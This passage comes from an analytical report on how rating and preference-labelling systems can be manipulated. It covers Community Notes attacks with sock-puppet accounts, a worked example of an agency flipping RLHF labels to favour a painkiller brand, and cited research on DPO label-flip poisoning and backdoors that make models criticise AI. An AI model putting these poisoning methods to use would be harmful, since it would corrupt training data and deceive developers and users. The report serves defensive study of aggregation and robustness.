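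Here $\mu$ is the average rating, $i_u$ is how generous the contributor is and $i_n$ is how helpful the note is. $f_u$ and $f_n$ place the contributor and the note on a single scale of viewpoints, which usually corresponds to politics. X can display a note only if $i_n$ is above a threshold, typically 0.40. When only one side likes a note, the last term explains the ratings and $i_n$ stays low, so a note needs support from people who usually disagree with each other. Ten cloned accounts with the same record therefore have much less effect than ten with different records.

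According to *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, the filter described earlier keeps a contributor's ratings only if at least two thirds of them match the system's decisions. A contributor who is otherwise wrong 20% of the time could therefore lie on 33 chosen notes out of 200 and still pass.

Selvam and colleagues designed an attack that makes an attacker's accounts appear to disagree with each other. X publishes its code and, after 48 hours, its note ratings. An attacker can use these to train a model that predicts a note's helpfulness and viewpoint from its text, then have each account rate notes as a person with a chosen viewpoint would. In a simulation with 100 accounts that rated 100 notes each, the accounts' estimated viewpoints ranged from −0.4 to 0.4. Accounts with opposing rating histories can then all rate the same note as helpful.

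The table shows how many notes less than two weeks old could cross the threshold with fewer than ten added ratings. The middle column uses the range of viewpoints from the simulation, and the last column uses a wider range found among real contributors.

| Note's score before the attack | Simulated range | Wider range |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Below 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
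| Below 0.40 (all notes under the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

Occasionally, an account can raise a note's score most by rating it as not helpful. With contributors' own numbers held fixed, the system in effect fits a straight line to the ratings, with viewpoint on the horizontal axis, and uses the line's height at viewpoint 0 as the note's score. Suppose everyone so far has a viewpoint of −0.5 and rated the note 1 (helpful). If an account at −1 rates it 0 (not helpful), the line through both points reaches 2 at viewpoint 0. The real system penalises extreme values, so the effect is smaller.

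Selvam and colleagues estimate that manipulating one note costs $30.50, based on ten phone plans at $3 a month and ten ratings at 5 cents each. Building a record of 100 ratings for each account would add about $50 at the same rate. They think the most promising response is to let accounts affect a note only when the platform selects them. X now recalculates a note's score using only ratings that it asked contributors for, and it holds the note back if the two scores differ too much. If X asked 1% of contributors, an attacker would need 100 times as many accounts, and the phone plans would cost $3,000 instead of $30. That figure comes from the cost model, not from a test of the filter on X.

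Several other safeguards make the attack harder than the $30.50 figure suggests. X looks for accounts that often rate the same notes together, so reusing accounts is risky. It also recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters and requires at least four helpful ratings from each side of the viewpoint scale, though the attackers' accounts are designed to meet this last requirement. Honest contributors may also rate a note back down once it appears. Selvam and colleagues analysed only the core formula and did not include other users' reactions. Four of the seven authors work on Community Notes for X, so they know the system well but also have an interest in how secure it looks.

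In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, the coordinated attack described earlier needed far more raters, about 20% of those simulated, to suppress one side's helpful notes. The share of that side's notes that appeared fell from around 20% to 1%. As few as 5% of raters could be enough if honest raters were polarised or chose which notes to rate according to viewpoint. The sudden fall in one side's notes could reveal the attack. The company could similarly track how often brand X wins from one batch to the next.

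These attackers needed to make up 5% to 20% of all raters, partly because they wanted to hide every helpful note from one side and partly because the simulation assigned the notes each of them rated. Selvam and colleagues' attackers needed fewer than ten ratings because they could use all their accounts to rate one note. Attackers can't choose what to rate when a labelling company assigns comparisons at random.

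## Checking a guarantee against a preference-labelling job

Suppose the company gives its next 10,000 comparisons to 100 accounts instead of 250, still with five labels on each. The marketing agency runs 20 of the accounts and wants brand X to win 50 painkiller comparisons in which it is the worse answer. The platform assigns items at random. Honest raters have an accuracy of 0.8, and the agency's accounts have earned a rating of 0.95. No published experiment covers this job, so the figures below are original calculations from these assumptions.

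### How many targets the agency wins

Each account labels 500 comparisons and meets two or three of the targets. The chance that exactly $a$ of a target's five raters work for the agency is

$$\binom{20}{a}\binom{80}{5-a}\Big/\binom{100}{5}.$$

The agency's accounts always vote for brand X, and the honest raters err independently.

| Agency accounts among the five | Chance | Wrong label, equal votes | Wrong label, log-odds weights |
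|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.9% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| 1 | 42.0% | 18.1% | 59.0% |
| 2 | 20.7% | 48.8% | 100% |
| 3 or more | 5.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Average over all targets | | 24.9% | 52.7% |

In the row with one agency account and four honest raters, brand X wins under equal votes if at least two of the four err, which has a chance of $1-0.8^4-4(0.2)(0.8^3)=18.1\%$. Under log-odds weights, the agency's 2.94 and one mistaken rater's 1.39 add up to 4.33, which beats the other three raters' 4.16, so one mistake by an honest rater is enough. The chance of at least one is $1-0.8^4=59.0\%$. Two agency accounts outweigh three honest raters by 5.89 to 4.16, even if no honest rater errs.

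If all 100 accounts were honest, about three of the 50 labels would be wrong. With the agency's accounts in the pool, about 12 are wrong when votes count equally and 26 when they are weighted by estimated reliability.

The margin of 4.33 to 4.16 is narrow, so the result depends on the agency's exact rating:

| Rating of the agency's accounts | Targets with a wrong label |
|---|---|
| 0.80 to 0.889 | 25% |
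| 0.889 to 0.941 | 36% |
| 0.941 to 0.996 | 53% |

If the agency's accounts are right on 95% of ordinary comparisons and lie on every target, their true accuracy is 0.945, so even an exact estimate would put them in the bottom row.

Extra labels help much less than they did against smaller attacks. With 20 labels on each target instead of five, the share of wrong labels falls to about 9% under equal votes but only to 41% under reliability weights. The agency supplies 20% of the votes but holds 35% of the weight, and buying more labels doesn't change either share. If the agency held more than about 22% of the accounts, extra labels would eventually make the weighted result worse. Under equal votes, the threshold is 37.5%.

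As in the earlier comparison of methods, the damage doesn't show in average accuracy, which rises from 94.2% with only honest accounts to 96.3% with the agency and reliability weights. A guarantee of 99% average accuracy wouldn't protect the painkiller comparisons, because it allows 100 wrong labels and the agency wants only 50 labels to be wrong. Limiting the agency to five targets would require a guarantee of 99.95%.

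### What to ask about a guarantee

The table compares four of the guarantees described earlier with one for a method that gives raters no weights. In *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, Guo and Kong (2025) designed this method for a single question put to a group.

| Question | Jagabathula and colleagues (hard penalty) | Kleindessner and Awasthi | Ma and Olshevsky | Steinhardt and colleagues | Guo and Kong |
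|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who counts as corrupt? | Attackers, with a separate allowance for honest raters who ever err | Anyone who departs from the one-coin model, up to almost half | Up to $F$ of the raters who share items with any one person | Everyone outside a reliable group, which may be a minority | Up to $k$ of the raters on the item |
| Can attackers see other raters' labels? | Yes | No | Yes, but the theorem doesn't cover the attackers' own scores | They know how reliable raters behave, but not which items the requester will check | Yes, and they know the true answer |
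| How must the company assign items? | Any way, but the limit depends on it | Every pair of raters shares many items | Shared items connect the raters closely | At random | No requirement |
| What does it promise? | A maximum number of wrong labels | Accurate estimates of raters' accuracy | Accurate estimates for honest raters | The average quality of a selected set | The smallest possible worst-case regret on an item |
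| What data does it need? | A correct honest label on every item | Far more than 1,000 shared items per pair | Exact agreement rates between honest raters | Many ratings from each rater and some from the requester | The number of attackers on the item |
| Does it assume a true label? | Yes | Yes | Yes | The requester's own ratings serve as the truth | Yes |

The hard penalty's guarantee fails on the first question, as it did in the larger pool, because every honest rater sometimes errs.

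Kleindessner and Awasthi's guarantee requires 52 one-coin raters out of 100, and the company may well have 80. But two accounts have labelled only about 20 of the same comparisons. With that overlap, the formula gives $\beta\approx0.57$ and $\beta^{1/4}\approx0.87$, so the bound is almost useless here too.

Ma and Olshevsky's condition on shared items holds if every pair of accounts shares some comparisons. With $F=20$, each group needs 41 outside partners, and splitting 100 accounts into halves gives each half 50. However, the theorem assumes exact agreement rates, and a rate based on 20 items varies by about 10 percentage points by chance.

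Steinhardt and colleagues' guarantee covers choosing the best items from a collection, so it doesn't fit a job that needs a label on every comparison. The influence limiter doesn't fit either, because it depends on the right answers being revealed later.

A buyer should therefore ask which condition in the table the job violates. If the seller can't answer one of the questions, the buyer should assume the least favourable answer and run the attack test.

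### When there is no true label

All these calculations treat brand X as the wrong answer. But the 20 accounts might belong to 20 people who sincerely prefer it, and their labels can look exactly like those of a colluding bloc.

Reliability weights also give such a minority an influence that has little to do with its size. If the 20 people agree with everyone else on other subjects and have a rating of 0.95, brand X wins 53% of the painkiller comparisons. If they hold the same opinion about painkillers but have unusual tastes on other subjects too, their rating falls to 0.6 and brand X wins 14%.

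Whether this matters depends on what the labels are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* distinguishes labels that extend the developer's own judgement, labels that provide evidence, and labels that have authority of their own. A company that wants raters to apply its written policy has something close to a true label, because it can decide disputed cases itself. If raters are helping to establish a medical fact, the Dawid–Skene model is at least a reasonable starting point. But if raters represent the public, giving a rater a low weight reduces that person's say in the result.

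In the Anthropic project mentioned in the first section, the researchers chose raters mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, not for how well they agreed with other raters. They banned only a small number whose work was very poor.

### Removing inconsistent raters

A company might avoid judging opinions by removing only raters who contradict themselves. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) shows that contradictions are common. One rater scored the same exchange of greetings at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated the harm of two equivalent requests for help sabotaging a reactor, giving one 100 and the other 0.

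They also used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, to study what happens when a company filters out inconsistent raters. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm. For each rater and theme, they divided the variance of the rater's scores within that theme by the variance expected in a random group of the same rater's scores. They counted a high ratio as inconsistency.

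Raters whose inconsistency was below the median gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the others. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

The paper's appendix describes a simulation that drew five raters at a time and called a prompt harmful if most of the five scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed 17 verdicts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. The headline figure of 18.6% may combine the two, since 28 changes would be 18.6% of about 150 prompts. If so, removing the less consistent half alone changed about 11% of verdicts.

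Either figure is large enough to change what a reward model learns about harm, but neither is evidence that the filtered labels are better. A person who rates one privacy question harmless and another dangerous has high variance within that theme, but may simply be making finer distinctions. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model. They also found that demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in inconsistency, so a company couldn't use those traits to screen raters in advance.

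The data are also limited because, according to *PluriHarms* (2026), all the raters were in the United States, all the prompts were in English, and the raters judged the prompts instead of a model's answers.

Showing raters the same item twice is a more direct test. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and collecting at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. In this job, 20 repeats from each of 100 accounts would add 2,000 labels, or 4%. The repeats would expose people who answer at random, but an agency that always chooses brand X would pass, as would the 20 people who sincerely prefer it.

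### Reliability weights in model training

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* uses reliability estimates at two points in training. Its method, RGPO, first runs Dawid–Skene with three possible labels (first answer better, second answer better, or tie) and discards the comparisons it estimates to be ties. It then adjusts the weight of each remaining comparison in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

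The adjustment depends on how strongly reliable raters agree. Let $P$ be the share of the reliability scores on one side of a comparison, leaving out raters who voted for a tie. The method calculates

$$s=1+P\log_2P+(1-P)\log_2(1-P),$$

which is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when the two sides are equally strong. It multiplies the comparison's loss by $\tfrac12(\tanh(s/\lambda)+1)$, where $\lambda$ controls how sharply the multiplier changes. With $\lambda=1$, the multiplier ranges from 0.5 to 0.88, so the most contested comparison still counts for 57% as much as a unanimous one.

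Suppose one agency account and one mistaken honest rater overturn the votes of three others. If RGPO uses the ratings from the example as reliability scores and doesn't estimate a tie, it trains on the wrong label with a multiplier of 0.51. The multiplier reduces the damage, but the model still learns to prefer brand X. A tie estimate could also benefit the agency, because the company then loses a comparison that might have counted against the brand.

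The tests used two datasets and two language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. One dataset, MultiPref, has 10,461 comparisons and 227 raters. The other, HelpSteer2, has 11,824 comparisons but no rater identities, so the researchers treated each label position in the record as a separate rater. On MultiPref, adding RGPO to ordinary DPO raised the Llama model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, from 43.7% to 46.6%, but slightly lowered the Qwen model's, from 78.2% to 77.1%. Most of the other results improved, some by a lot.

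These results are fair evidence that reliability estimates can help with noisy labels. The paper mentions adversarial labels as a possibility, but its main experiments don't include a rater who lies on chosen comparisons. The method also discards many comparisons as ties. Their share rose from 12% under a plain vote to 29% on MultiPref and from 12% to 32% on HelpSteer2. People may really want different things in some of those comparisons.

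### How few altered labels can matter

Under reliability weights, the agency wins about 26 labels, which are 0.26% of the batch but about half of the company's evidence about brand X. Suppose a reward model scores the painkiller answers only by whether they recommend the brand. Fitting it with the Bradley–Terry loss then sets the difference in score between answers that recommend the brand and answers that don't to the log-odds of the consensus labels.

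| Labels used | Painkiller comparisons that brand X wins | Effect of recommending brand X on the score |
|---|---|---|
| All raters honest | 6% | −2.8 |
| Agency present, equal votes | 25% | −1.1 |
| Agency present, reliability weights | 53% | +0.1 |

A real reward model also learns from other medical comparisons, which could weaken or strengthen this effect.

Researchers have studied how an attacker should choose which labels to change. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, analyse DPO for a simple "log-linear" model, which scores an answer by a weighted sum of its features. They prove that flipping a label changes the gradient of the training loss, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, by

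$$\beta\,\big(\psi_{\text{preferred}}-\psi_{\text{rejected}}\big).$$

Here $\psi$ is an answer's list of features, $\beta$ is a training setting, and "preferred" and "rejected" refer to the label before the flip. Training moves the model against the gradient, so the flip pushes it towards the answer that the rater had rejected. A flip changes the gradient by the same amount throughout training, so an attacker can calculate every flip's effect beforehand and look for a set of flips whose effects add up to the push they want.

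In one test, Yang and colleagues built the attacker's target by flipping seven labels. The search then examined 50 comparisons from a dataset of human preferences and recovered a set of seven flips. After retraining, the model was about 19 times as far from the clean model as from the target. The test shows that an attacker can find the right flips, but not that seven are enough for every goal. Yang and colleagues also prove that the number of flips must grow with the size of the push the attacker needs, and give conditions under which no attack with a given number of flips can succeed.

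*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) finds that removing a few comparisons can change which language models come top in a Bradley–Terry leaderboard. This finding concerns rankings, not the training of a reward model.

More poisoned data sometimes has less effect. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) poisoned 10% of the comparisons to teach models to criticise AI whenever a prompt touched on the subject. After DPO, the attack worked on 30% of test prompts for one model and 7% for another. The models learned to rate the poisoned answers more highly, but this only partly carried over to their own answers. The number of altered labels is a poor guide to the damage, so the company should test the trained model on questions about the attack's target.

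A defence at the training stage can't easily replace good labels. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) remove the $K$ comparisons whose flips could change the model most, or reduce their influence, without trying to identify liars. The company has to supply an upper limit on the number of flips.

In their main test, which they describe as a stress test, an attacker flipped 30% of 160,000 comparisons. When the attacker flipped the comparisons with the largest effects, removing them reduced the distance to the clean model from 0.155 to 0.018. Against an attack aimed at a particular target, the method improved on a matched defence by only 9%. In smaller attacks, the loss of good data could outweigh the benefit, and the agency's 26 flips would be a very small attack.

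### Aggregating without rating anyone

Guo and Kong's method ignores raters' records, so accounts can't earn trust on easy items and spend it elsewhere. With answers coded as 0 and 1, it discards the $k$ lowest and the $k$ highest labels on an item and averages the rest. For five labels and $k=1$, the results are:

| Votes for the first answer | 0 or 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

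A reward model can train on these fractions directly. If the company needs a definite label, it can pick one of the remaining three raters at random and use that rater's label.

Guo and Kong prove that this truncated mean has the lowest worst-case regret, provided that the share of attackers on the item is low enough. Regret here is the expected distance between the rule's output and the truth, minus the same distance for an ideal rule designed with knowledge of how the honest raters' errors are related. The worst case includes attackers who know the true answer and honest raters whose mistakes coincide. The proof assumes that honest raters are equally accurate.

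With one attacker and four honest raters at 0.8, and both answers equally likely, the regret is

$$\frac{(1-0.2)\times0.2}{1-2\times0.2}=0.27.$$

A plain average of the five labels would have an expected error of 0.36. A majority vote would be wrong 18% of the time if the honest raters erred independently, but up to 40% if their mistakes came in pairs. The truncated mean is therefore worse than a majority vote when errors are independent and better when they are strongly related.

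Rounding the truncated mean to the nearest label turns it back into a majority vote, so the company benefits only if it uses the fractions or the random choice. In Guo and Kong's experiment with image classifiers, the random choice and majority voting both reached about 96% accuracy when the attackers opposed the majority. A company therefore has little reason to replace a majority vote when it needs definite labels and its honest raters are good.

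The theorem also stops applying when attackers make up more than 37.5% of an item's raters. Two agency accounts among five raters make 40%, where the rule with the best worst-case performance ignores the labels. Random assignment puts at least two agency accounts on 26% of the comparisons.

Equal influence doesn't remove every reason to lie. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes how raters can gain by misreporting when a reward model combines judgments from people who use different, unrecorded criteria. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) finds that if raters always give the same answer to the same comparison, this kind of training approaches a rule under which a rater can't gain by lying. That result is about an individual rater's incentives, so it doesn't cover coordinated lying across the agency's 20 accounts.

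### An order for the decisions

1. The company should first decide whether the comparisons have a right answer or whether it wants to know what people prefer. If it wants preferences, it should give each verified person an equal vote and choose the pool to represent the people who matter. It shouldn't weight anyone by agreement with the majority.
2. If there are only a few sensitive comparisons, as with the 50 here, people the company trusts should label all of them.
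3. For the rest, the platform should assign comparisons at random, stop raters from skipping them and limit the labels from each account.
4. The company should start with a majority vote, or with the truncated mean if its training method accepts fractions.
5. It should add reliability weights only if they improve the labels on audited comparisons and survive a planted attack. In this job, the weights would correct about 29 more of the 9,950 ordinary labels than equal votes and lose 14 more of the targets. Even those 29 depend on the agency, because the honest raters are all equally accurate.
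6. If raters differ enough for weights to be worthwhile, the company should cap them. In this job, a cap of 2 would reduce the share of lost targets from 53% to 25%, the same as under equal votes.
7. A published guarantee should affect the choice only if the job meets all its conditions and the guarantee limits the damage to the comparisons that the company needs to protect.
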